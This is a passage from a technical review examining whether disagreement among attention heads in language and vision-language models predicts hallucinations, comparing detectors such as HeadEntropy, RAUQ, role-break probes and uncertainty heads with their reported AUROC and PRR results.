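| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Head 5 | Head 6 |
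|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine types | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Credit risk | 0.95 | −0.43 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Diabetes | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.98 | −0.40 | 0.97 |
| Liver disease | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.99 | −0.62 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy lost | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Head 5 disagrees with the model's output on diabetes and liver disease but agrees with it on credit risk, where head 2 disagrees instead. The figures contradict the accompanying text, which puts the heads within 0.05 to 0.10 of their average. The model is right on about 85% of test rows across the 49 datasets, so a head that disagrees with its output over a whole dataset is almost certainly disagreeing with many right answers. Removing head 5 doesn't reduce accuracy on average, but neither does removing head 6, which nearly always agrees with the output, so low importance alone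 doesn't explain disagreement.

The correlations combine right and wrong predictions, so head 5 might still oppose wrong predictions more strongly. But they do show that a warning based on the raw number of disagreeing heads would go off constantly on some datasets and hardly ever on others.

### Errors that heads do not cause

Even a perfect measure of conflict between heads would miss errors that arise outside the heads. For example, Agarwal and colleagues collected solutions in which a model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign but did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In one, Qwen-2.5-72B gave a determinant as 323 instead of 83 because it had written a minus where it needed a plus. Across five models, the wrong sign's lead over the correct one usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers, and a few late feed-forward blocks contributed much of that lead.

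Across 147 determinant errors from Qwen, the wrong sign scored an average of 5.19 higher than the right one. Replacing the output of the most influential of 12 candidate heads with an average value reduced this gap by 0.17 and corrected none of the errors. Removing the component that distinguishes plus from minus in the outputs of five feed-forward blocks at once reduced the gap by 2.52 and flipped 24 signs, compared with about two for random sets of five blocks.

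The best head therefore had under 7% of the blocks' joint effect. However, this compares one head with five blocks, and the best single block reduced the lead by only 0.46. In a fairer test, the researchers zeroed every head in layer 77, which contains the top candidate, and still corrected none of Qwen's errors.

The result is less clear for Gemma-3-27B on calculus problems. Zeroing all the candidate heads that favoured the wrong sign reduced that sign's lead by 0.80, close to the 0.91 from the feed-forward blocks, and flipped 5 of 73 signs. Even there, the heads act through later feed-forward blocks. No single head flipped a sign in any model or task the researchers tested, but they tested only 5 to 12 candidate heads each time, out of the hundreds or thousands in each model.

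Qwen's errors also reverse the expected link between conflict and error. Two of its late feed-forward blocks push towards minus whichever sign the model is writing. When Qwen correctly writes a plus, a block between them pushes strongly towards plus. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the errors occur when nothing opposes the push towards minus, so in this case internal conflict accompanies the right answer.

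Heads can also agree with each other and conflict with the feed-forward blocks. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports that when models receive an image contradicting common knowledge, a few heads in the upper layers push the output towards the image, while feed-forward blocks push it towards the stored fact. According to earlier work cited in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models ignore a supplied text either because heads fail to retain what they attended to or because feed-forward blocks overwrite it with memorised facts. If every head carries the right date from a document to the last token but the feed-forward blocks outweigh them all, the answer will be wrong and comparing the heads won't reveal the error.

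### Measuring against a baseline

A warning therefore has to be a departure from a head's usual behaviour. To measure it, researchers could record the head's contribution on many right answers and then compute

departure = (contribution now − usual contribution) / usual variation

where the usual variation is the standard deviation over those right answers. Take a suppression head that usually contributes −2.4 to the leading answer, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A contribution of −2.5 is strong opposition but lies only a third of a standard deviation below normal. Another head usually contributes +0.2 with the same variation. If it contributes −1.0, its opposition is weaker in absolute terms but four standard deviations below normal, which makes it the better candidate for a warning.

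The baseline has to come from correct answers to prompts similar to the one being scored. Two of the four heads in Gemma-2b reversed their effect when the input grew from a sentence to a paragraph, and in TabPFNv2, which head disagreed with the others depended on the dataset. A baseline built from short trivia questions could therefore make every long document look like a likely error. A score that counts only unusually high disagreement would also miss a pattern like Qwen's if it occurred among heads, because it would appear as unusually low disagreement.

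No baseline helps when a model has learned a mistake and its heads recall it as smoothly as they recall a true fact.

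## Do heads that disagree predict a wrong answer?

Most studies that compare heads with each other use models that describe images. These models' errors are easy to check, because an object in a caption either appears in the picture or doesn't.

### Invented objects

Li and colleagues, who compute how much the heads diverge in their attention to the image, worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model. They had it describe photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have labelled everyday objects in 80 categories. They counted an object word in a caption as hallucinated if the object was missing from the photograph's labels.

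Their first comparison found that attention to the image was more spread out for hallucinated words than for real ones (p < 0.01). Attention concentrated on the computer when the model named one that was in the picture, but scattered across the image when it named a potted plant that wasn't. But they measured the spread as the entropy of attention averaged across heads, which can't by itself show whether the heads disagreed.

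A second test uses the divergence itself. Li and colleagues sorted words into groups by divergence, averaged over layers, and the share of hallucinated words rose with it. This is the relationship a warning would rely on. However, they show it only as bars in a chart, without an AUROC, so it is hard to say how many errors a warning would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. The appendix adds example attention maps but no further test. (The paper does include ROC curves, but for the gap between attention to text and attention to the image, which involves no comparison between heads.)

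Most of the analysis relates divergence to token entropy instead. The two rose together for both real and hallucinated words, but at similar levels of divergence, the hallucinated words had higher token entropy. This suggests that token entropy carries information about errors that divergence lacks. Showing the reverse would require testing whether, among words with the same token entropy, those with higher divergence are wrong more often. Without that evidence, divergence may be just an indirect measure of uncertainty already visible in the output. Word position could also explain part of the pattern, since invented objects cluster towards the end of captions.

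Token entropy may not be a good stand-in for error. In *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested it on the same model's captions of COCO photographs and got an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The two teams may have computed entropy differently or selected different words. Still, a correlation with token entropy can't replace a test against errors.

Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that disagreement impairs a model, but their theorems don't quite address disagreement. The first gives an upper bound on the complexity of a simplified transformer with H heads, and the bound grows with

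√(H × ā² + Σ (a_h − ā)²)

Here a_h is a limit on the size of head h's matrices, and ā is the average of those limits. The paper interprets the second term as a penalty for inconsistent heads. But the expression under the root equals Σ a_h², so it depends on how large the matrices are, not on where the heads attend. The matrices are also fixed after training, so the bound is the same for every word the model writes and can't explain why a particular word is wrong. The second theorem gives a tighter bound when each head's output carries more information about the correct word. Two heads could both carry that information while attending to different things, such as the wheels and the windows of a bus.

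*SAKED* offers weaker evidence. Its cross-head stability score averages the overlap between selected heads' attention to the image in one layer, so a high score means agreement. In one example, the heads attend to similar regions when the model writes "bus" but to scattered regions when it writes "people", though the image contains no people. In another, the score is high in layers 27 and 28, where the logit lens gives more accurate predictions, and lowest in the final layer, which produces a hallucinated word. *SAKED* reports no AUROC or other detection result for the score, and a few chosen examples can't establish how often the pattern holds.

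### Which head changes

Cross-head divergence would stay the same if two heads in a layer swapped attention patterns. But Wang and colleagues found that a lot of the information about errors lies in which head changes, and in which direction.

Researchers divided each head's attention into four shares: attention to the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own earlier output. They tested these shares as predictors of hallucination, along with the ratio of text attention to image attention and how evenly the head spread its attention across the image. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, on captions and on yes/no questions about whether an object was in a picture. For most of the six features, a high value went with hallucination in some heads and with correct output in others. The association between image attention and hallucination also reversed between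 captions and yes/no questions, and the layers where image attention mattered most differed between the models.

One reason is that hallucinations come in several kinds. Wang and colleagues grouped LLaVA's hallucinated words by how attention had shifted and found three clusters: one with unusually high attention to the image, one with unusually low attention to the image, and one with unusually high attention to the model's own earlier text. A rule that treats low image attention as a warning would miss the first cluster.

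Heads also differ in how much attention they normally give the image. Suppose head A normally gives it 60% of its attention and head B gives it 10%. On a hallucinated word, A falls to 40% and B rises to 30%. The average is 35% in both cases, so it can't be used to detect the error. The two heads' shares are also closer together, so a disagreement score would fall just as the model makes a mistake.

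Wang and colleagues captured such changes by measuring how far each head's four shares departed from their averages on correct words, in units of the head's usual variation. They call these departures "role-break". A linear classifier trained on them separated hallucinated words from correct ones well. They then removed information from the departures to see what the classifier had relied on. The table gives AUROC.

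| | LLaVA, captions | Qwen, captions | LLaVA, yes/no | Qwen, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departures labelled by head | 0.913 | 0.904 | 0.967 | 0.985 |
| Same departures, sorted by value | 0.672 | 0.724 | 0.915 | 0.934 |
| Overall size of the departures | 0.555 | 0.675 | 0.866 | 0.890 |

Sorting keeps the spread of the departures but discards which head produced each one. For LLaVA, this removes more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing on captions, and for Qwen nearly half. The test uses departures from a baseline, so it doesn't directly measure the divergence that Li and colleagues use. But it suggests that any score that ignores which head is which will lose a lot on captions.

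Adjusting for each head's baseline adds almost nothing to the classifier. With LLaVA on COCO captions, averaging the heads in each layer gave an AUROC of 0.827, and keeping them separate raised it to 0.926. Subtracting each head's baseline and dividing by its usual variation left it at 0.926. This makes sense because a linear classifier trained on labelled examples can learn the right offset and scale for each head anyway, which a formula without training cannot do.

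The finished detector converts the four shares into three log-ratios per head. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, so it yields 3,072 features. The detector's average AUROC over six models and four benchmarks is 0.932. Its AUROC ranges from 0.929 to 0.970 on captions that the models wrote for COCO photographs, but is lower, from 0.823 to 0.859, on a benchmark where experts marked the errors in existing captions.

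The scores on yes/no questions are higher, averaging 0.970, but less informative, because Wang and colleagues supplied some of the answers instead of letting the model choose. If LLaVA would have answered "no" and they insert "yes", the detector may be responding only to that mismatch. On one of the two yes/no benchmarks, the probability that LLaVA gave to the supplied answer achieved an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.970 for the detector. On COCO captions, a similar score based on probability was no better than guessing.

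This is strong evidence that separate heads carry information about errors, but not that disagreement between them does. The detector can compare two heads by giving them weights of opposite sign. However, it learns from labelled errors which differences matter, and a larger difference between two heads may lower the risk of error it predicts.

### Unsupported answers in text

Lu and colleagues apply their method, TPA, to language models that answer from supplied documents. They aim to trace the sources of each word's probability, because they expect unsupported answers to draw on the wrong ones.

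The method uses the logit lens to read the word's probability before and after each attention and feed-forward block. If the probability of "1987" rises from 20% to 30% across an attention block, that block contributed 10 percentage points. The starting probability, the blocks' contributions and the effect of the final rescaling add up exactly to the final probability, because each intermediate reading is added once and subtracted once.

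TPA then divides each attention block's contribution among its heads, and divides each head's share according to where the head attends. Summing these shares over heads and layers gives the contributions of four sources: the question, the documents, the earlier words of the answer and the current token. The feed-forward blocks, the starting probability and the final rescaling bring the total to seven. Lu and colleagues average each source's contribution separately for 18 word classes, including nouns and numerals, and train decision trees on the resulting 126 averages.

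On RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that people have checked against documents, AUROC was 0.787 for Llama-2-7B, 0.868 for Llama-2-13B, 0.821 for Llama-3-8B and 0.910 for Mistral-7B. For Qwen3-8B it was 0.824, but there another language model supplied the labels. That judge had agreed with human labels 82% of the time in a separate check. (For a second dataset, of 100 answers, the results include a negative AUROC for one rival method. An AUROC can't be negative, so that column probably mixes in another statistic.)

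These features contain very little information about conflict between heads. TPA gives all the heads in a layer contributions with the same sign, which hides any opposition between them.

Adding up the heads by source then removes more information. If one head attends to 1987 in the document and another attends to 1994, both count towards "documents". The features can still show a conflict between larger parts of the model, such as when the attention blocks lower a word's probability while the feed-forward blocks raise it. A comparison between heads would miss this kind of conflict.

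As with image models, the signs of a likely error vary between models. A large contribution to numerals from the final rescaling was associated with hallucination in Llama-2-7B but with correct answers in Llama-2-13B. A fixed rule based on this feature would therefore fail on one of these two closely related models.

Lu and colleagues also tested NoVo, a 2025 method by Ho and colleagues. NoVo uses a small reference set to find heads whose output vectors are reliably longer or shorter when a statement is true, then takes a vote among them. Its AUROC on RAGTruth ranged from 0.761 to 0.851 over the same five models. It trailed TPA on four of them and was marginally ahead on Llama-3-8B, at 0.826. A vote among heads can be close or lopsided, so NoVo comes closer to measuring disagreement. But the AUROC figures evaluate the result of the vote and don't show whether that result is wrong more often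 when the heads are split.

Therefore, neither TPA nor NoVo tests whether text models make more errors when their heads disagree. Kim and colleagues' random-masking experiments come closer, although they measure what happens when heads are missing.

### Does making heads agree prevent errors?

If disagreement causes hallucinations, reducing it should prevent them. Li and colleagues tried this with a method they call AFIP. In each layer after the first few, it selects the heads that respond most strongly to the image. For each image patch, it computes the mean and variance of those heads' attention scores, which are the numbers that softmax turns into weights (here without their signs). Every head in the layer then gets the same adjustment:

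new score = old score + mean − α × variance

AFIP boosts a patch more if the selected heads respond to it strongly, and less if their responses to it differ. It also reuses attention from earlier words, and skips heads whose attention to text is very dominant.

The table shows the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, over 500 COCO photographs.

| | Ordinary decoding | AFIP | AFIP without the shared adjustment |
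|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.4% | 16.8% | 49.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 49.7% | 18.4% | 45.3% |
| Shikra-7B | 62.0% | 18.0% | 46.8% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 39.4% | 17.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen-VL | 28.2% | 16.6% | 25.8% |

These are large reductions, and most of the benefit disappears without the shared adjustment. But the measure doesn't penalise a caption for leaving things out, so a model can improve its score by writing less. Limiting LLaVA-1.5-7B to 64 tokens lowered its rate under ordinary decoding from 55.4% to 22.4%. At that length, AFIP lowered the rate further, to 13.0%. On yes/no questions about objects, where length doesn't matter, AFIP raised the same model's accuracy only from 84.9% to 87.1%.

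The results for different caption lengths are also inconsistent. With AFIP, LLaVA's hallucination rate was 21.6% at a limit of 128 tokens and 15.0% at 256. The decoding always picks the most probable token, so a higher limit should only extend the same captions, and a longer caption can't contain fewer invented objects. The images or settings must have differed between the runs, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

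Even if the benefit is real, it may not come from agreement. If the adjustment adds 1 to the score of every image patch, each head's preferences among patches stay the same, so the cross-head divergence doesn't change. But a head that gave the image 20% of its attention now gives it about 40%, and gives less to the text. More attention to the image could reduce hallucinations by itself. Li and colleagues found that invented objects were much more common among the words with the least attention to the image.

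The variance term is the only part of the formula that directly penalises disagreement, and they report that the results were not sensitive to its weight, α. The mean can also make heads agree more when it favours some patches over others, so agreement may still contribute to the results. The experiment can't separate the effect of agreement from that of the extra attention to the image.

*SAKED* uses agreement among heads to choose between layers, without changing the heads themselves. It adds the cross-head score to two others, which measure how little the logit-lens prediction changes from one layer to the next and how little each head's attention moves from one word to the next. From a handful of candidate layers, it picks those with the highest and lowest totals, then boosts words that the highest-scoring layer favours more strongly than the lowest-scoring one.

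Across five models, this reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 42.8% to 35.0%. In an ablation on four of the models, removing the cross-head score raised the average rate from 35.7% to 38.1%. The rate rose from 38.0% to 44.8% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 30.4% to 33.0% for InternVL3, but by only 0.2 points, or one caption in 500, for each of the other two. Changing a single tuning parameter moved InternVL3's rate between 30.2% and 33.4%, so its increase could easily be noise. Only LLaVA-1.5 clearly benefited from the score. Because the method doesn't make heads agree, even that benefit shows only that agreement helped to identify a useful layer.

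Wang and colleagues instead reversed the model's "yes" or "no" answer whenever their detector classified it as wrong. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on AMBER, one of the yes/no benchmarks, from 83.5% to 91.3%. A good detector would raise accuracy this way whether the changes in the heads caused the errors or resulted from them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the changes could be a cause, a consequence or even a partial attempt at self-correction.

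When a model describes an object that isn't in the picture, disagreement among heads may plausibly be a symptom of the error rather than a cause. Suppose the model is about to write "potted plant" because living rooms often have one. The picture has no plant for the heads to attend to, so they attend to different places. Their disagreement could help detect the error, but forcing them to agree would not make the description correct. This explanation also suggests that the signal could miss other errors. If the model gets the colour of a real bus wrong, the heads may all attend to the bus and so agree despite the error.

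A better experiment would redistribute each head's attention among the image patches while keeping its total attention to the image fixed. It could make the heads agree on the relevant object in some runs and on a random region in others. If disagreement itself causes errors, agreement on the random region should also reduce them. It might well increase them instead, because agreement can suppress heads that favor the correct answer. When Jiang and colleagues removed the heads that counteracted a false premise, all five of their models hallucinated more.

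## Can attention heads predict errors without being compared with each other?

A detector can use attention heads without comparing them with each other. Several methods whose names suggest disagreement, such as "attention divergence", measure each head separately and then combine the results. Some of these methods predict errors well, but that isn't necessarily evidence about disagreement among heads.

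### How widely one head spreads its attention

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, Gijs van Dijk compares each head's attention pattern with a uniform one, which gives every available token the same weight. With T tokens, each uniform weight is 1/T, and the KL divergence simplifies to

KL(p ‖ uniform) = ln T − H(p)

The second term is the head's own entropy, so the score is within-head spread with the sign reversed. It is zero when attention is perfectly even and rises as attention becomes more concentrated. The first term depends only on length, so a head that splits its attention equally between two tokens scores 3.9 with 100 tokens available and 6.2 with 1,000, even though its attention is no more concentrated.

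Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*, measure the same property with a different formula:

score = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

This is the chance that two tokens drawn at random according to the head's weights would differ. It is 0 when the head puts all its weight on one token and 0.5 when the head splits its weight evenly between two. It approaches 1 as the head spreads its weight evenly over more and more tokens.

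The formula comes from softmax, which turns a head's raw attention scores into weights. A small increase in one token's raw score raises that token's weight at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Adding these rates over all tokens gives

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = Σ pᵢ − Σ pᵢ² = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

because the weights sum to one. A weight of 0.5 responds at a rate of 0.25, while a weight of 0.99 responds at a rate of only about 0.01. A head that has settled on one token is therefore hard to move, and a head with divided attention is easy to move.

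Training adjusts a model in many small steps, and these rates affect how far each step can shift a head's attention. Ostmeier and colleagues hypothesise that training tends to eliminate attention patterns that are easy to shift. If such a pattern appears in a trained model, the model may be handling something it did not learn well.

They offer this as motivation for the score, not as a guarantee. A high score shows that a training step could move the head, but whether the step would move it also depends on whether that improves the prediction. A head that averages over many tokens might keep a high score throughout training because spreading its attention is useful.

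A test of this idea used OLMo-2-1B, a model whose developers released copies saved at different stages of training. The heads' average entropy fell as training went on, as the hypothesis predicts. But the test covered only one small model, and because it looked at training as a whole, it doesn't show that the questions with high scores in a finished model are the ones the model learned badly.

### Averaging over all the heads

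The simplest way to use such scores is to average them over all heads and answer tokens and treat a high average as a warning. This requires no labelled examples. Ostmeier and colleagues tested the average, which they call HeadEntropy, on five models and five datasets. Its mean AUROC was 0.736, compared with 0.646 for token entropy and 0.685 for the attention score from LLM-Check, an earlier method based on the logarithms of attention weights.

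The results by model are much less even. The table gives AUROC averaged over the datasets, and includes ICR, a score based on updates to the residual stream. (The averages across its rows differ slightly from the overall figures; for HeadEntropy, the row averages 0.741.)

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadEntropy | 0.815 | 0.821 | 0.800 | 0.733 | 0.536 |
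| LLM-Check attention score | 0.769 | 0.743 | 0.691 | 0.740 | 0.501 |
| Token entropy | 0.580 | 0.628 | 0.576 | 0.706 | 0.723 |
| ICR | 0.271 | 0.421 | 0.465 | 0.773 | 0.522 |

HeadEntropy is best on all three Qwen3 models. On Gemma-4-12B, ICR and the LLM-Check score outperform it, and on Llama-3.1-8B it is little better than guessing, while token entropy reaches 0.723. Averaged over Gemma and Llama alone, token entropy scores 0.71 and HeadEntropy 0.63. HeadEntropy's overall lead therefore depends on three of the five models being Qwen3.

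It is even uncertain whether attention is more spread out or more concentrated when a model is wrong. HeadEntropy assumes that it is more spread out. Van Dijk similarly expected a model without reliable knowledge to have diffuse attention, but found that divergence from uniform attention tended to be higher for wrong answers, especially among the most extreme values. Some heads were concentrating their attention unusually strongly.

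Answer length could explain part of this. In van Dijk's data from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, longer answers from Llama-3.2-3B were more often wrong. Using length alone to predict errors would give an AUROC of 0.64. The divergence includes ln T, so it also rises as an answer gets longer. But the two studies also used different models, and an average can mix heads that change in opposite directions during an error, as Wang and colleagues found in image models.

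### Following one head in each layer

Averaging attention heads can also hide a signal that only a few of them carry. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B what King Henry is holding in a portrait of Henry VIII. The model answered that he is holding a falcon, but he is holding gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 attended strongly to the preceding token through most of the answer, but that attention dropped sharply at "falcon". Across a larger set of answers, attention in heads like this one differed clearly between right and wrong answers, but the difference mostly disappeared when the researchers averaged all the heads in the layer.

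RAUQ (recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification) first finds the head in each layer that gives the preceding token the most attention, averaged over the answer. This requires no labels. The selection is often very stable. In layers 12 and 13 of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the rule picked the same head for every input in both a translation dataset and a question-answering dataset. RAUQ compares heads only to make this selection, and the other heads' attention has no further effect on the score.

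RAUQ then gives each token a confidence. For the first token, this is the probability P that the model gave it. For every later token,

confidence = α × P + (1 − α) × attention to the preceding token × preceding token's confidence

The last term carries uncertainty from earlier words to later ones. A model may write a wrong name with low probability, then assign high probability to the words that follow from it, so probabilities alone would make those later words look safe. α is 0.2 for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

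Finally, for each layer in the middle third of the model, RAUQ averages −ln(confidence) over the answer's tokens, then keeps the highest average. Suppose an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. The table shows what happens in one layer if the selected head's attention to the preceding token stays at 0.7, or if it drops to 0.1 at the second token and then recovers.

| | Confidence, token 1 | Confidence, token 2 | Confidence, token 3 | Layer's score |
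|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention stays at 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Attention drops at token 2 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

The probabilities are the same in both rows, so a score based only on them would see no difference.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on twelve datasets of questions, summaries and translations. Across four base models with 7 to 10 billion parameters, its mean PRR was 0.384, compared with 0.357 for perplexity, a standard score that averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Their AUROC scores were nearly the same, at 0.716 for RAUQ and 0.710 for perplexity.

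RAUQ is equivalent to perplexity when α is 1, so the gap between their scores is what the attention term adds. On Llama-3.1-8B, RAUQ's mean PRR was 0.413. Removing the attention weights but keeping the recurrence, which carries confidence forward, lowered it to 0.330, while keeping the weights but removing the recurrence lowered it to 0.388. Attention was weak on its own, with a PRR of only 0.144 when the same rule was used to choose heads for the LLM-Check score, which doesn't use probabilities. The head's behaviour seems to be useful mainly as a correction to the probabilities.

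That correction is smaller in instruction-tuned models, where RAUQ replaces each token's probability with a confidence based on token entropy and sets α to 0.9, leaving little weight for attention. RAUQ's mean PRR over two such models was 0.379, compared with 0.365 for token entropy alone. This fits results from Kim and colleagues suggesting that RAUQ's strength comes largely from its entropy term.

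The researchers also measured the selected head's attention against its own running average, which should help if errors coincide with departures from the head's normal behaviour. This improved results on some datasets but lowered the mean PRR from 0.413 to 0.361 when they used the difference from the average, and to 0.289 when they used the ratio. However, the running average came from the answer being scored, so if attention is low from the first word of a wrong answer, the baseline is low too. A baseline built from many right answers could give different results.

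RAUQ can miss errors that repeat widespread false beliefs. Vazhentsev and colleagues examined the 20 answers RAUQ rated most suspect and the 20 it rated least suspect among those Llama-3.1-8B gave on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. Of the most suspect answers, 95% were wrong, but so were half of the least suspect. Most of the errors in the least suspect group were widespread false beliefs. The model had presumably learned them from its training text, so neither its probabilities nor its attention gave much sign of error.

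### Learning which heads to use

RAUQ selects heads by a fixed rule. Other methods learn from labelled answers how much weight to give each head. Van Dijk averages each head's divergence over the answer and passes the averages to a logistic regression. The regression multiplies each average by a learned weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes many of them to exactly zero, so the regression uses only some of the heads.

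The table gives the probe's AUROC on four datasets. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from supplied passages, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

These are good results for a method that uses neither the text nor the output probabilities. But each probe was tested on questions from the same dataset it was trained on, and the highest score comes from the smallest dataset, with 272 questions per run.

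Van Dijk reports that the signal is concentrated in the middle layers. If the selected heads were spread evenly, the middle third of the layers would contain 33% of them. It contained 54% in Llama and 46% in Mistral, but only 36% in Qwen. Removing the middle layers from the Llama probe on TriviaQA lowered its AUROC from 0.858 to 0.844, a bigger drop than removing the early or late layers caused. But removing the 50 heads with the largest weights raised it from 0.858 to 0.872. That change is just as large, so the evidence that the middle layers matter most is weak. The information seems to be spread over many heads that can substitute for one another.

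The signal also appears to peak on names and numbers. This is plausible, since factual errors usually occur there, but a sample of 1,445 words from TriviaQA answers can't establish it. Names made up 73% of the 1% of words with the most extreme divergence, but that 1% is only about 15 words, and names made up 67% of the whole sample. Numbers had high divergence on average, but there were only five of them.

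No selected head occupied the same layer and position in all three models, but the models were trained separately and have different layouts, so heads with the same function could easily be in different places. The differences between datasets within each model are a bigger problem. No head was selected for all four datasets, so a probe that works on trivia may depend on heads that are uninformative about arithmetic. A head in Mistral's layer 31 came closest, being selected for three of the four.

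Ostmeier and colleagues trained a similar probe on their own score and tested how well it works when the questions change. On datasets like those used for training, the probe's AUROC was 0.87, level with a probe trained on the model's hidden states (the vectors in the residual stream). On other datasets it fell to 0.74, but the hidden-state probe fell further, to 0.62. Lookback Lens, which uses the ratio of each head's attention to the prompt and to the generated text, fell from 0.82 to 0.65.

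The plain average over heads, without any training, also had an AUROC of 0.74 in this comparison. Learning separate weights for the heads therefore added 0.13 on familiar data and nothing on unfamiliar data. The signal that generalizes is in the overall spread of attention, and the extra accuracy comes from dataset-specific patterns among heads. Vazhentsev and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested RAUQ. The best trained detector had a mean PRR of 0.538 on its own datasets, compared with RAUQ's 0.432, but no trained detector averaged more than 0.279 when the test dataset was held out of training.

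These probes may partly be learning which questions are hard. Van Dijk's features reached an AUROC of 0.767 on TriviaQA using only the prompt, compared with 0.871 using only the answer. In the first version of their paper, Ostmeier and colleagues got an average of 0.74 from the question's tokens. The figure was lower, 0.60, on HotpotQA, where the supplied passages contain the answer. A probe that recognises obscure questions can be useful, for instance for passing them to a stronger model, but it would give much the same warning whether or not the model then answered correctly.

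### Uncertainty heads and the labels they need

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, train a more powerful detector called an uncertainty head. It is a small separate transformer, not an attention head, and it attaches to a finished language model without changing the model's answers. For each token, it receives the weights that every attention head places on the last few tokens (between one and five works best) and the probabilities of the model's top candidates for that token. It then estimates whether a particular claim in the text is false.

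Training the uncertainty head requires labels for individual claims. Shelmanov and colleagues had a model write 3,300 biographies, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to split the text into claims and mark each one as supported, unsupported or impossible to judge. This cost about $100. They found these labels to be around 90% accurate in most languages. Labels made from one model's writing worked substantially worse for training another model's uncertainty head, and the researchers recommend building a new training set for each model.

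They measured performance by PR-AUC, which is higher when a detector finds more false claims and flags fewer true ones. Its chance level is the share of claims that are false. On biographies by Mistral-7B, the uncertainty head scored 0.660, the best method without training scored 0.496, and chance was 0.291. On seven new subjects, including films, books and landmarks, the corresponding averages were 0.44, 0.28 and 0.15. The uncertainty head transferred better than van Dijk's selected heads would suggest, but the new prompts were still requests for facts about well-known things.

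Attention was more useful to this detector than hidden states. On biographies, an uncertainty head scored 0.582 when trained on hidden states alone, 0.617 on attention alone, and 0.642 on attention with probabilities. Shelmanov and colleagues attribute the lower score for hidden states to overfitting, because hidden states contain a lot of information about the subject matter.

Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, found the opposite ranking. They measured how widely each head in Qwen3.5-9B spread its attention and how much it gave to each part of the text. A detector based on these features was far less accurate than one based on hidden states from a layer chosen for its performance. Attention and the other weaker signals correctly classified a third to a half of the answers that the hidden-state detector got wrong, but random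 guessing would get about half of them right. Combining all the signals raised AUROC by 0.016 to 0.021 on unfamiliar datasets, which is better evidence that the weaker signals add information. Whether attention beats hidden states therefore seems to depend on the task and on how carefully researchers build the hidden-state detector.

Shelmanov and colleagues note that even a well-trained uncertainty head can't help when a model has been trained to give misinformation, because the model will be confident in its false answers.

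### Could these methods be detecting disagreement anyway?

A plain average such as HeadEntropy can't measure disagreement between heads, because it depends only on how widely each head spreads its attention. If a document gives two dates, the average is the same whether every head concentrates on 1987 or half of them concentrate just as strongly on 1994.

A trained probe can make a limited comparison between heads because, like the detector from Wang and colleagues, it can give two heads weights of opposite sign. With a weight of +1 on head A's spread and −1 on head B's, the weighted sum is high when A's attention is wider than B's and low when B's is wider. A measure of disagreement would be high in both cases, but no weighted sum of the two spreads can be. Even a more complex probe can't recover the conflict over dates from spreads alone, because two heads that focus equally sharply on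 different dates have identical spreads.

The uncertainty head gets more information because it receives the weights on individual tokens. Its network can also combine them in ways that a weighted sum can't, so it could in principle learn to detect when two heads attend to different recent words. It still couldn't detect two heads attending to different dates in a document hundreds of tokens earlier. Good performance doesn't show whether it compares heads, since the behaviour of individual heads may be enough to predict errors.

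Researchers could test whether comparing heads helps by training one probe on each head's spread, training another with cross-head divergence as an extra feature, and testing both on the same answers. If the second probe did better on unfamiliar datasets, that would show that disagreement contains information about errors that the individual spreads don't.

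## What does switching heads off at random reveal?

Switching heads off directly tests whether the model's answer depends on them, while attention patterns show only where the heads attend. Kim and colleagues turned this test into an error score called attention-subnetwork mutual information (ASMI), where a subnetwork is the model with some of its heads switched off.

The idea relies on attention heads being redundant. If a document clearly supports an answer, several heads probably carry the relevant information, and the prediction should stay the same if a few are switched off. Kim and colleagues expected fragile predictions, which depend on one or two heads, to be wrong more often.

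They also predicted that the score would help with grounded questions but lose its advantage on closed-book ones. To answer a grounded question, heads have to move information from the supplied text to the answer. For a closed-book question, the model relies on facts that earlier research locates mainly in the feed-forward blocks, which ASMI doesn't disturb.

### From one answer to forty predictions

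The model first writes a single answer, choosing the most probable token at each step. The text of this answer then stays fixed while the method does the following:

1. In one layer, about 60% of the way through the model, set the output of each head to zero with a probability of 15%.
2. Run the remaining layers and record the model's prediction at every token of the answer.
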